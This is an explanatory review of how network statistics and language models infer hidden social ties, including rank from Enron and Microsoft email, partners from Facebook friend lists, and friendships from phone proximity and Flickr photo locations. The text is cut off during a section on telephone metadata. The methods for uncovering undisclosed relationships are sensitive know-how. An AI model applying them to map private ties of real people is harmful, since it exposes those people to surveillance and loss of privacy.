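# Measuring How Well Language Models Map Hidden Social Structure from Public Traces

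## What is inferred, from what, and how success is scored

Social network inference is the attempt to work out relationships between people, called ties, from the records their activity leaves behind, called traces. Traces include emails, posts, call records and mentions in documents. With enough of them, an observer can often tell who manages whom, who listens to whom and who confides in whom, even where nobody has written it down. Social scientists have long mapped ties with interviews and questionnaires. Since about 2004, researchers have also tried to recover them from email with statistical methods, and language models can now read the messages themselves. How well inference works depends on the ties sought, the traces available and the scoring method.

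In an invented example of the task, Marta writes to Owen, copying Lena, that he must hold the supplier contract until Marta has approved his cost figures. Owen replies to both that Marta will have the figures by noon. A few minutes later he writes to Lena alone, asking her to look at the figures first, since she knows what Marta will accept, and to keep quiet about the mistake in last month's report. Lena replies that he should redo the second table and that she will talk to Marta. At two o'clock Marta tells them both that she has spoken to Lena and that the contract can go ahead without the figures.

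A reader's likely guess that Owen reports to Marta is reasonable but uncertain, because Marta might run finance and have authority over contracts but not over Owen. The evidence that Lena influences Marta is somewhat better, since Marta reversed a decision after talking to her, but Lena could be Marta's superior, in which case the influence comes only from rank. The safest inference is that Owen trusts Lena, because he gave her something that could hurt him. Nobody could tell from these five messages whether Lena trusts Owen. The conversation that seems to have settled the matter is recorded only in Marta's mention of it.

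### Reporting lines, influence and trust

A reporting line is the formal tie between an employee and a direct superior. It is the easiest of these ties to check because the organisation keeps an official record of it. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes formal hierarchy as the kind that organisations make visible through job titles, reporting relationships and charts. If everyone except the person at the top has exactly one superior, the chart is a tree in the mathematical sense, and a firm of n people has n − 1 reporting lines.

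A real organisation chart can be an imperfect answer key. *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network* (2014) examined a large scientific research organisation with both line managers and programme managers (matrix management), and found that interactions between the two groups systematically departed from the prescribed pattern. In an organisation with this structure, "who is her boss?" may have two correct answers. People also join, leave and move, so a chart from March is a poor answer key for emails from the previous year.

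Informal influence is the power to change what others do or decide without relying on formal rank, and there is no official list of who has it. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff reviews the usual definitions of power, including the political scientist Robert Dahl's, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. Researchers can't directly observe what B would otherwise have done, so they rely on indicators. Domhoff lists four, which are who benefits, who holds the important posts, who wins when people disagree, and who has a reputation for power. Each can mislead. People in leading posts sometimes have only formal authority, part of a decision may stay hidden, and newspaper publicity can inflate a reputation. The effect of publicity matters a good deal to anyone working from public traces, because news coverage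 is one of their main sources.

Surveys are the common method inside organisations. *Formal Hierarchies and Informal Networks* (2020) gave each of the 155 employees of a small American local government the full staff list and asked about their dealings with everyone on it; 92% responded. *Hand hygiene* (Lee, McLaws and colleagues, 2019) asked nurses on two Malaysian hospital wards which five colleagues they would want to lead the promotion of hand washing. On one ward, management had already picked the promoters. The nurse with the most nominations there, 36, was not among them, and the most nominated of management's choices had 25.

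However, survey answers depend heavily on the question. In *Frequent pattern mining in multidimensional organizational networks*, Gadár and Abonyi (2019) asked staff at three organisations fifteen questions, each of which produced a separate network among the same people. At one, an arts organisation, 71% of the links between colleagues included "gets along easily with me" and only 9% included "is capable of managing colleagues". A score for inferring "influence" therefore means little unless the reader knows which question produced the answers.

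An experiment can come closer to Dahl's definition. *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues, 2016) analysed a fitness trial in which phones recorded how active people were and each participant had two "buddies", who either saw that person's progress or earned money from it. Activity rose more when participant and buddy each considered the other a friend, and also when only the buddy considered the participant a friend. There was no significant effect when only the participant considered the buddy a friend. The analysis covers just 76 people, but it measures changed behaviour, which few studies of influence do.

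A trust tie is a relationship in which one person relies on another at some risk. It has a direction, and often only the two people know of it. In *Informal Networks*, a guide for managers that draws on real companies under fictional names, Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) ask employees whom they would trust to keep a concern about work in confidence. They map the answers separately from those about advice and daily talk. At one computer company, many colleagues went to a man called Harris for technical advice, but he had only one trust link, and the task force he led made no progress. The chief executive thought another manager, Calder, was near the centre of the trust network, but the survey showed Calder at the margin. Since a chief executive with fifteen years in the job can make this mistake, inferring trust ties is a demanding test for a model.

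Trust also does not follow from the reporting line. Brower, Lester and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Trust Between Managers and Subordinates*, questioned both members of 155 manager–subordinate pairs at a hotel and resort company. The correlation between managers' trust in their subordinates and subordinates' trust in their managers was only 0.16. In 51% of the pairs, one person's trust was above the median and the other's was not, which is about what random pairing would produce.

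Even the people in a relationship misjudge it. Almaatouq and colleagues also asked 84 students to rate how close they were to one another and to predict the ratings they would get back. The students expected 94% of the friendships they named to be mutual, but 53% were. In five other surveys, the mutual share ranged from 34% to 53%. Friendship is not the same as trust, but Lusher, Robins and colleagues (2012), in *Trust Me*, found a similar gap in a top management team, where the network of expressed trust differed in structure from the network of perceived trust.

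This makes it difficult to build an answer key. Krackhardt and Hanson advise managers to discount any survey answer that the other party does not confirm. That is sensible for "whom do you talk to every day?", because both people took part in the same conversations. Applied to trust, the rule would delete every one-sided tie, and one-sided ties seem to be common. A better key for a trust tie is the trusting person's own report, though people may not report their trust honestly.

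### What the observer can see

Metadata are the facts about a communication, such as its sender, recipient, time and length, while content is the text itself. An observer with only the metadata of the invented exchange would learn that five messages passed among three people and that only Owen and Lena wrote to each other privately. The sign-off, the confidence and the reversed decision appear only in the content. Rachel Cotterill makes the general point in *Using Stylistic Features for Social Power Modeling* that metadata alone can reveal only so much about a relationship, and that people write differently depending on whom they are writing to.

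One advantage of metadata is scale. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) used monthly email counts, without message content, for about 197,000 employees of a large software company, along with the official reporting tree. Employees who were closer together in the tree emailed each other more, but neither of two published methods for rebuilding the tree from the counts did consistently better than a simple baseline. Both methods rest on simple assumptions about how contact varies with rank and distance, and in this company senior and junior people far apart in the tree emailed each other more than they would if contact declined steadily with distance. A strong statistical association between email counts and hierarchy therefore does not guarantee that the tree can be reconstructed from the counts.

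The other question is how the observer came by the traces, and there are broadly three levels of access:

- **Public material** is what anyone can read: posts, news, company websites, official registers, open mailing lists.
- **Leaked or disclosed archives** hold private messages that a leak, a court or a regulator has put into other hands. The emails of the collapsed energy company Enron are the standard example.
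- **Internal records** are what an employer or a platform holds about its own people.

Much of the evidence comes from archives and internal records, so it bears only indirectly on what public traces reveal. The software company's email counts are internal, as are the 27,188 Slack messages used in *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026). Seven language models estimated from these messages what each member of staff knew about, and the researchers compared the estimates with the ratings that 27 of the staff gave themselves. The best model was off by 21 percentage points on average, and having more messages from a person helped only a little. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) uses data closer to public traces. It studies the mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body that works largely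 in the open and whose official roles are known, but it uses only who wrote to whom.

Public material and internal email contain different evidence about social structure. An outsider sees almost none of the private requests and confidences from which a reader could infer trust, and people who write for an audience choose what to show. But a web page may state a job title that no email in the archive mentions. A result from internal email could therefore overstate how much an outsider can learn about trust and understate how much they can learn about rank.

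### Keeping score

Researchers represent a set of ties as a network in which each person is a node and each tie is an edge between two nodes. A directed edge runs from one node to another, so "Owen trusts Lena" and "Lena trusts Owen" are separate edges, and either can exist without the other. Reporting lines and trust ties are both directed.

Centrality measures describe how prominent a node is. Lee and colleagues use three common ones. Degree centrality, in their study, is the number of nominations a person receives. Closeness centrality reflects how short the paths are from one person to everyone else. Betweenness centrality counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, which picks out go-betweens. At the software company, senior staff had more email contacts on average, so centrality can help rank people, but it does not identify anyone's boss.

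Scoring a map requires ground truth, an independently known answer. For reporting lines this is the personnel database, and for everything else it is usually a survey. Precision is the share of predicted ties that are real, and recall is the share of real ties that the method finds. A method can raise precision by predicting only the most certain tie, or raise recall by predicting every possible tie, but either approach lowers the other measure. Researchers therefore often report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

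The trouble with scoring social maps is that most pairs of people have no tie. Take a firm of 200 people under one chief executive. It has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, of which 199 are reporting lines, or one pair in a hundred. Suppose that a method finds 90% of the lines and wrongly flags just 1% of the other 19,701 pairs. That sounds excellent, and the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged as a line | Not flagged | Total |
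|---|---|---|---|
| Real reporting line | 179 | 20 | 199 |
| No reporting line | 197 | 19,504 | 19,701 |
| Total | 376 | 19,524 | 19,900 |

Precision is 179 ÷ 376, or about 48%, so more than half of the lines on the resulting chart are false, even though the method wrongly links only one in a hundred unrelated pairs. F1 is about 0.62.

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the method classifies correctly, hides this. It is 98.9% here, but a method that claimed no ties at all would score 99.0%. Josephs and colleagues met the same problem in their comparison. One of their measures gave equal weight to errors on edges and on non-edges, which made a method that tended to draw few edges look better than it was.

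The problem is worse in larger organisations because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. If a method still finds 90% of the real reporting lines and wrongly reports 1% of the other pairs, its chart for a firm of 2,000 would have a precision of about 8%. Requiring the method to name exactly one superior for each employee reduces the problem. It then makes only 199 claims in the smaller firm, and every wrong name is also a missed line, so precision and recall are equal. Trust and influence have no such constraint, since a person may trust nobody or a dozen colleagues.

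Where no chart or survey exists, researchers often ask people to read the messages and label the ties. *Annotations for Power Relations on Email Threads* (2012) did this for 122 email conversations, with separate labels for hierarchical power, power in the situation at hand, influence, and control of the communication. *Who's (Really) the Boss?* (Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab, 2012) likewise contrasted the power people perceive in an exchange with the power the hierarchy confers. These labels record a reader's judgement, so researchers need to know whether a second reader would agree.

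Raw agreement misleads for the same reason as accuracy. If two annotators each mark five of the same 100 pairs of people as unequal in power, and only one pair is marked by both, they still agree on 92 pairs. Chance-corrected agreement is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, puts chance agreement here at 90.5% and gives a score of 0.16. A measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the same labels. Defenders of Gwet's measure argue that kappa is too harsh when one answer dominates. Whether or not they are right, scores from the two measures can't be compared directly.

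*The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used a version of Gwet's measure to calculate agreement on 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films, each labelled by two native speakers. The annotators agreed well on the category of a relationship (0.85 for the French scenes and 0.97 for the Arabic) but less on the difference in power between two characters (0.57 and 0.44). Atif and colleagues suggest that such disagreement may reflect real variation in how people perceive power rather than careless labelling. If so, a model's label can differ from one annotator's without being wrong.

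## Reading rank from email, 2004 to 2025

Most early research on inferring rank from email used the messages of one company, Enron, a Houston energy firm that went bankrupt in December 2001. In February 2002 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began investigating whether Enron and other companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states, and Enron's email became part of the evidence. On 26 March 2003 FERC announced its findings and put most of the evidence on its website. Its press release, *Commission Readies Tough Action Based on Staff Report Citing Market Manipulation* (2003), gave the total as more than two terabytes.

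FERC had invited objections in advance, but Enron sent none. Two days after the release, the company filed the first of seven motions to remove material, and worried employees called FERC's hotline. The personal details online included social security numbers, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003). On 7 April an appeals court ordered FERC to take down all the Enron emails, which FERC did that day. It later restored everything that nobody had objected to and reviewed the other 124,697 documents. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) completed the review. Over three rounds, FERC marked about 29,000 documents for permanent removal and about 96,000 for release.

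According to the catalogue entry for the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought a copy of the emails, staff at the research institute SRI repaired it, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University put it online. This version has about half a million messages and no attachments, and its editors deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages in an earlier version, or 200,399 after they removed duplicates and computer-generated folders. They wanted to test programs that sort email into folders. Most earlier studies of that problem had used the mail of one to five people, often the experimenters themselves.

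The Enron email archive became the standard test because researchers had almost no other data. In *Smart Roles*, Jin, Heimann and colleagues (2019) call it the only public email collection with information about employees' roles. But it holds the mailboxes of only about 150 people, mostly senior managers. Everyone else appears only in messages to or from those people, so a clerk who wrote mainly to other clerks barely appears.

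### Who writes to whom

The first network studies assumed that senior people hold prominent positions in the email network. Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007) ranked Enron's staff by a mix of measures, including how quickly people replied and how many cliques (groups in which everyone emails everyone else) they belonged to. Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, point out that the 2007 paper did not measure how often the ranking was right. Diesner and Carley (2005), as summarised by Josephs and colleagues, argued that communication at Enron cut across formal positions more during the crisis than in the months before it, an early sign that the link between rank and contact was unstable.

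Most researchers tried only to predict people's rank, which is easier than identifying their bosses. Josephs and colleagues list eleven studies of email and hierarchy at Enron, published between 2004 and 2020, and only one tried to reconstruct the organisation. In that study, Creamer and colleagues (2007) sorted people into levels and then connected those who had exchanged at least a certain number of emails. This procedure can give an employee more than one superior.

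Maiya and Berger-Wolf (2009) instead looked for the chart that best explained the contacts. They assumed two people are less likely to interact the further apart they are in the hierarchy. Suppose people one step apart have a 60% chance of emailing in a given month and people two steps apart have a 30% chance. Ana and Ben emailed, but Ana and Dev did not. If Ben reports to Ana and Dev reports to Ben, the probability of that pattern is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If Ben and Dev swap places, it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the first chart is the better explanation. For a whole network, the method looks for the chart that makes the observed contacts most probable. As *Exploring Hierarchies in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes, it works on undirected networks, so it ignores who wrote to whom and infers who is at the top from the pattern of contacts alone.

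Gupte, Shankar and colleagues (2011) did use direction. They studied online social networks, and assumed that people tend to connect to those above them and that connecting to someone lower causes "social agony". Give every person u a level r(u), with higher numbers for higher ranks. The agony of a connection from u to v is then

agony(u → v) = max(0, r(u) − r(v) + 1).

A connection to someone higher adds no penalty, one to an equal adds 1, and one to somebody two levels down adds 3. The goal is to find the levels that give the lowest total penalty. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, explains that without the "+ 1", putting everybody on the same level would give a perfect score of zero.

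Take four people. Dev writes to Ben and Carl, Ben and Carl each write to Ana, and Ana writes to Dev. Three possible rankings give these totals:

| Ranking | Cost of Ana's message to Dev | Cost of the other four connections | Total agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev 1, Ben and Carl 2, Ana 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone on level 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana 1, Ben and Carl 2, Dev 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The first ranking has the lowest possible agony, so the method puts Ana at the top. It does not determine whether Dev reports to Ben or Carl. In the textbook's terms, agony treats any network without loops as a perfect hierarchy, even if some people in it seem to have several bosses.

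*Faster way to agony* (2019) gives an algorithm that can compute agony for large networks, and notes that the related task of finding the largest part of a network that has no loops is much harder. But the ranking with the least agony is not always the true one, as *Resolution of ranking hierarchies in directed networks* (2016) showed using networks with a known hierarchy.

Email replies create another difficulty. If Ana and Ben write to each other, their two connections add a total penalty of 2 whether Ana is one level above Ben, Ben is one level above Ana, or they are equals. A two-way exchange therefore doesn't show which of them is senior unless the method also accounts for how many emails went each way. The researcher also has to decide whether connections normally run up or down the hierarchy. *Faster way to agony* uses the email of a large institute as its example and assumes that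 connections run from upper levels to lower ones, whereas Gupte and colleagues assumed the opposite. Switching between these assumptions reverses the whole ranking.

### How people write to those above them

Other researchers looked for rank in the wording of messages. Bramsen, Escobar-Molano and colleagues (2011) studied how Enron employees phrased messages to superiors and to subordinates. They trained and tested a system on only 142 pairs of people and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, released neither the system nor the test data. Gilbert (2012) used the ranks of 132 people to label an email "upward" only if every recipient outranked the sender, then trained a classifier to recognise such emails from short phrases. Gilbert published the phrases, so others could test them.

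Phrases can be very specific to one setting. A lawyer who says "Your Honor" to a judge gives away their relative rank at once, but the phrase is useless for reading a company's email. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for something more general. They used eight classes of common words that carry little meaning on their own, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, and measured how far people mirror one another's use of them. For a class of words m, the coordination of speaker b towards speaker a is

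C(b, a) = P(b's reply contains m, given that a's message did) − P(b's reply contains m).

If 50% of Ben's replies to Ana contain an article, but 58% do when her message contains one, his coordination toward her is 0.08. The measure is directional, so Ben may mirror Ana without her mirroring him.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues predicted that less powerful people would mirror the more powerful. They tested this on 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and justices of the US Supreme Court. In court, lawyers mirrored the justices significantly more than the justices mirrored them, and mirrored the Chief Justice more than the other justices. On Wikipedia, editors mirrored administrators, who have special powers over pages and users, more than they mirrored ordinary editors.

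Administrators unexpectedly mirrored other people more than ordinary editors did, despite having more power. Future administrators had already done so before their promotion, even more than candidates who later lost the election. Once promoted, they mirrored others less than before. Both personality and status therefore affected the measure, and the researchers could separate them only because they knew the date of each promotion. An observer with a single batch of messages could easily mistake an accommodating person for a junior one.

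The court records also show a form of power that does not depend on rank. Lawyers mirrored justices who later voted against them more than those who voted for them. The justices held the same office, but the lawyers had more need to persuade the sceptical ones. The annotators of the 122 email threads from the previous section likewise labelled situational power separately from rank. Prabhakaran and Rambow returned to the same four kinds of power in 2013.

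This study is more relevant to an outside observer than most work on Enron because Wikipedia discussions and court transcripts are public traces. Of the feature sets Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared, only mirroring was of real use in predicting status in one setting after training in the other. It works even on text stripped of all its meaningful words, so blacking out names and subjects would not hide it. The main results are averages over groups, though, and identifying the more powerful person in a particular pair is harder. In an informal check, two people who knew Wikipedia well judged which of two editors had the higher status and were right only 70% of the time.

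### Contacts against wording at Enron

By 2012, researchers had used both contacts and wording in Enron's emails to infer rank, but they lacked a good record of actual ranks to check their results against. Most relied on a list of job titles that covered only the people whose mailboxes are in the archive. Agarwal and colleagues found a better source in the organisation charts attached to some emails as Excel or Visio files. They came across the charts while reading a few hundred messages, then searched the rest of the archive for attachments of the same types and copied out every chart by hand.

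The result covers 1,518 employees and 2,155 direct links between a manager and a subordinate. Agarwal and colleagues then added indirect links, so that if A manages B and B manages C, A also outranks C. This gave 13,724 pairs in which one person outranks the other. A hierarchy in which each employee had at most one manager would have at most 1,517 direct links, so some employees must have more than one superior in the record, perhaps because the charts came from different dates.

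To predict rank from contacts, the researchers built a network from 279,844 emails, counted how many people each employee had exchanged email with, and assumed that in any pair the person with more contacts was the superior. Guessing would be right half the time. This rule was right 83.88% of the time, but its success depended heavily on whose mailboxes were in the archive:

| Mailboxes in the archive | Pairs | Correct |
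|---|---|---|
| Both people's | 440 | 79.31% |
| One person's | 6,436 | 93.75% |
| Neither person's | 6,847 | 74.57% |

The middle row overstates the method's accuracy. Investigators chose mailboxes that were likely to contain relevant evidence, and these mostly belonged to senior people. More of a person's contacts are also visible when the archive includes their complete mailbox. When it includes the mailbox of only one person in a pair, the rule therefore tends to pick that person, who was usually the senior one. Without those pairs, the rule's accuracy is about 75%, which is probably closer to how well contacts alone predict rank at Enron.

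Agarwal and colleagues compared the contact rule with methods based on wording in two ways. The first comparison covered all 13,724 pairs, but existing language systems could judge a pair only if the two people had emailed each other, and only about 2,600 pairs had. Even a system that judged all of those correctly and guessed the rest would score 59.61%, far below the contact rule. This ceiling is due to missing messages, so it is not evidence that language is a poor clue. The second comparison is fairer because it uses only the pairs who wrote to each other. On those pairs, a classifier using Gilbert's phrases was right 82.37% of the time and the contact rule 87.58%. But a list of phrases captures only a small part of what a reader can learn from an email. For instance, the classifier could not use the fact that one person approved another's holiday, so its score is weak evidence of how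 well a modern language model would do.

The task was also much easier than drawing an organization chart. The researchers told each method that one of two people outranked the other and asked which. They explicitly set aside the problem of finding such pairs, which make up 1.2% of the roughly 1.15 million possible pairs among 1,518 people. Direct reporting lines make up 0.2%. The 83.88% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a method would find such pairs.

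### Beyond Enron

Enron was also an odd company. Josephs and colleagues call it "uniquely dysfunctional" in the version of their paper published in 2024. That version identifies the large software company in their study as Microsoft. They had Microsoft's complete reporting tree for May 2019, so they could test the tree-building methods properly. They divided the company into 88 teams of 99 to 19,458 people and ran the methods on the 72 teams with no more than 3,000.

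The two methods that did not consistently beat a simple baseline in the previous section were agony and Maiya and Berger-Wolf's method. This result looks worse because the baseline starts from the wrong assumption. It was a minimum spanning tree, which connects everybody while keeping the total number of emails along the connections as low as possible. It therefore tends to link people who wrote to each other little, although at Microsoft people close together in the hierarchy wrote to each other most.

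Josephs and colleagues could trace why each method failed. When given the number of emails between each pair of employees, Maiya and Berger-Wolf's method uselessly placed everyone in every team side by side under an imaginary boss, so the researchers had to reduce the data to whether two people had emailed at all. Agony requires messages to run mainly in one direction through the ranks, but the researchers found no significant imbalance when they compared emails going up and down by the difference in level between sender and recipient. Agony's solution also cannot be a tree, so it could not match the real chart exactly.

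The simpler finding from Enron, that contacts and replies give some indication of seniority, held up to some extent in a healthy company. At Microsoft, employees nearer the top had more contacts on average, and they got replies to their emails more often than they replied to the emails they received.

Jin and colleagues provide another check by studying smaller companies. Their data came from an email application called Trove and covered about 568 million emails sent in 2017. They used only who wrote to whom and how often, not the text or subject lines. Their method, EMBER, records how well connected each employee's contacts are, and those contacts' own contacts, keeping sent and received mail separate. A classifier given the roles of 80% of the staff then labels the rest as officers, middle managers or workers.

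The researchers scored the method with AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is normally the score for guessing. It scored 0.80 at a company of 318 people, 0.82 at one of 183, 0.69 at one of 98, and 0.73 on the Enron emails. The two highest scores are less impressive than they seem, because most people at those companies were middle managers. If the researchers pooled the three groups in the usual way, a rule that used no email data and favoured the most common role would score about 0.78 at the first company and 0.82 at the second. At Enron, where the three groups are similar in size, the same rule would score about 0.56. The email network therefore seems to have added a lot of information at Enron and very little at the first two companies.

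At every organisation except Enron, EMBER did best when it took account of both the direction and the number of emails. At Enron, these details made it slightly worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the fraud crisis had made people's email behaviour erratic.

They also compared roles across companies. Most employees of the 318-person company had email patterns like those of senior people at the 98-person one, and university professors had patterns like those of top officers at small firms. The same pattern may therefore indicate an executive in one organization and an ordinary employee in another. This matters for an outsider, who would rarely know the roles of 80% of a company's staff and might have to rely on a classifier trained elsewhere.

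### A language model reads the archive

Network methods could not distinguish a report to a superior from an order to a subordinate, and the early language methods relied on set phrases or common words. A language model can classify an email by its purpose. In *Vertical Information Transmission in Organizations*, Bregolin (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort Enron's emails into those that provide information, request information or delegate a task, and to discard the rest. Bregolin added ranks from more than 400 attached files to the emails that Agarwal and colleagues had processed. After cleaning, the dataset had 82,173 emails from 1,130 employees.

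Information mostly flowed upwards. About 67% of emails provided information when the recipients included the boss of the sender's boss, compared with about 42% when they included a subordinate's subordinate. Emails to superiors also used more technical and precise language, while delegation more often went downwards. The pattern weakened in a crisis. In the week after the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned in August 2001, superiors writing to their subordinates became more likely to provide information and less likely to ask for it.

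Bregolin already had the ranks from the charts, so the model did not infer them. But the figures give a rough idea of how much an email's purpose could help in inferring rank. Suppose an observer knows that an email went either two levels up or two levels down, and thinks both equally likely. If the observer then learns that the email provides information, the chance that it was sent upward rises from 50% to about 61%. One message is a weak clue, but many messages between the same people could add up to a stronger one.

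Some of the labels are wrong. Bregolin prints a random selection of classified emails, and in one an employee writes only that they would like to take some days off in July. The model labelled this a request for information. The emails had also been public for about twenty years, so the model's training data may have included them.

### Influence and trust without rank

Almost all of these studies checked their answers against job titles, organisation charts or official roles. The Enron archive has no survey of whose advice people followed or whom they trusted. The studies come closest to testing influence when they check their answers against annotated email threads, but those annotations record a reader's judgement.

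This affects what counts as a mistake. If a junior employee at Enron had more contacts than a senior one, Agarwal and colleagues' method ranked the junior employee higher, and the scoring counted this as an error. Sometimes the method was wrong, but some of these employees may have been like Harris, whom many colleagues consulted for technical advice at the computer company Krackhardt and Hanson studied. The network would then be a good guide to their influence but not their rank, and an organisation chart cannot distinguish these cases from real mistakes.

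These studies were even further from measuring trust. Two people who exchange forty emails a month may be close confidants or may just share a project, and an observer can't tell which from the number of emails or from a classifier trained on rank. Agarwal and colleagues' test uses only pairs in which one person outranks the other, so it also leaves out colleagues of equal rank. Between equals, an observer could look for signs of trust without having to separate them from deference to a boss.

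## Finding undisclosed ties in contact records, locations and friend lists

Researchers can also look for ties other than rank, such as friendship, marriage and collaboration, without reading messages. The simplest methods use the known ties in a network to predict the rest.

### Shared contacts

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, set out the task of forecasting which new ties will appear in a network. Researchers can use the same scores to guess at ties that already exist but are missing from the record. The most basic score for two people x and y is the number of contacts they share:

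common neighbours(x, y) = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|,

where Γ(x) is the set of people with a tie to x. Another score, which Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised to judge whether two personal home pages were related, gives more weight to shared contacts who know few other people:

Adamic/Adar(x, y) = Σ 1 ÷ log |Γ(z)|, summed over every shared contact z.

Take six people. Nadia and Tom both know Ruth and Paul, Paul also knows Ines and Yusuf, and there are no other ties. With natural logarithms, three of the unconnected pairs score as follows:

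| Pair | Shared contacts (number of people each knows) | Common neighbours | Adamic/Adar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia and Tom | Ruth (2), Paul (4) | 2 | 1.44 + 0.72 = 2.16 |
| Ruth and Paul | Nadia (2), Tom (2) | 2 | 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.89 |
| Ines and Yusuf | Paul (4) | 1 | 0.72 |

The first two pairs have the same number of common neighbours. Adamic/Adar ranks Ruth and Paul above Nadia and Tom because Nadia and Tom both know Paul, and a shared contact who knows so many people is weaker evidence of a tie.

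Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested these scores and many others on co-authorship in five fields of physics. Each method used papers from 1994 to 1996 to predict which pairs of active authors would write together for the first time in 1997 to 1999. It made as many predictions as there were new pairs, so its precision and recall were equal. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field. Common neighbours was right 18 to 47 times as often, and Adamic/Adar 17 to 55 times as often.

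These multiples correspond to low accuracy. Adamic/Adar had its highest multiple in condensed-matter physics, where 8% of its predictions were right (92 of 1,150). The highest accuracy for any method in any field was about 16%. One reason is that between 71% and 83% of the new pairs had no earlier co-author in common, so both scores were zero for them.

The multiple also depends on who is in the network. Counting common neighbours beat chance by a factor of 6 among authors at two computer science conferences, and by a factor of 147 in a database of papers collected from across the web. In a broad population, random guesses mostly pair people from unrelated fields, so almost any sensible method looks good by comparison. A method that far outperforms chance across a whole city could therefore be of little use within one office.

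### Partners on Facebook

The number of shared contacts is also a rather poor guide to a person's closest tie. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner on their profile. They tried to pick the partner out of each user's friends using only the record of who was friends with whom. Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends was right 24.7% of the time.

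This rule often picks a colleague or an old classmate. People who work or study together tend to know one another, so any two of them share many friends. A partner usually knows a few people from each part of the user's life, and those people don't know each other. Backstrom and Kleinberg called this pattern dispersion and defined it as

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t), summed over every pair s, t of mutual friends of u and v.

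Here d(s, t) is 1 if s and t are not friends and have no common friends in u's circle other than u and v, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Claire shares five friends with her colleague Joe, and all five know one another. She shares only three with her husband Sam: her sister, a neighbour and a school friend, who are connected only through the couple. Counting mutual friends ranks Joe above Sam. But Joe's dispersion is 0, because every pair of the five are friends, while Sam's is 3, because none of the three possible pairs are.

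Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends identified the partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version that also accounts for the mutual friends' own dispersion reached 50.6%. Since every user had at least 50 friends, a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time. The refined measure found 60.7% of spouses but only 34.4% of the partners of users "in a relationship". It worked better on older relationships, probably because a couple's friends take time to get to know both of them. For unmarried couples in the first year, counting how often the user viewed each friend's profile worked better, but only Facebook has those counts. Combining the network with records of messages, photos, profile views and other activity raised overall accuracy to 70.5%.

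All these figures assume that the user has a partner, much as the Enron test used only pairs in which one person outranked the other. When Backstrom and Kleinberg used the network alone to predict whether a user was single, they were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always answering "not single". Single people can also have high-dispersion ties, such as a sister or an old friend who knows people from different parts of their lives. Even among married users, the person with the highest score was sometimes another relative. High dispersion is therefore good evidence that a tie matters, but it doesn't show what kind of tie it is.

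### Being in the same place

Phones record contact without any effort from their owners, unlike friend lists, which people make on purpose. Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009) tracked 94 people at MIT for about nine months using phones with logging software. The phones recorded calls and used short-range Bluetooth signals to detect which other participants were nearby. The researchers compared the logs with what participants said about their friendships and reported that they could infer 95% of the friendships from the logs alone. The time and place of contact mattered because colleagues are together at work on weekdays whether or not they like each other, while friends also meet at weekends and outside work.

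A phone can detect nearby phones that belong to strangers. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, used signal strength to help separate strangers from people the owner knows. When two phones detected each other only weakly, they were less likely to be near each other again, and their owners were less likely to be friends online.

Logs like these are internal records, but Crandall and colleagues (2010) got similar evidence from public photographs. They compared the places and times of photos on Flickr with its users' contact lists. According to a Cornell University account (Steele, 2010), as few as three coincidences at different times and places could predict with high probability that two users had a tie.

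Three coincidences can be strong evidence of a tie because each one multiplies the odds that two users know each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pair of users in 10,000 know each other, and that friends are 30 times as likely as strangers to be in the same place on the same day. The chance that two users know each other is then 0.3% after one coincidence, about 8% after two, and about 73% after three.

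The calculation works only if the coincidences are independent. Three photos from one concert are a single coincidence, which thousands of strangers may share. Gizmodo reports that controlling for such events remained a challenge for the research. It also notes that the photos can be of landmarks, with no people in them. Someone who posts them may not realize that the photos disclose a friendship.

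### Telephone records

US law protects the metadata of a communication much less than its content, and the National Security Agency used to collect telephone metadata in bulk. The usual defence is that metadata are less invasive, an argument that *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls at least partly flawed. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested it with more than 800 volunteers, who installed an app that shared their phones' call and text logs but no content. The researchers checked their inferences against information from Facebook.

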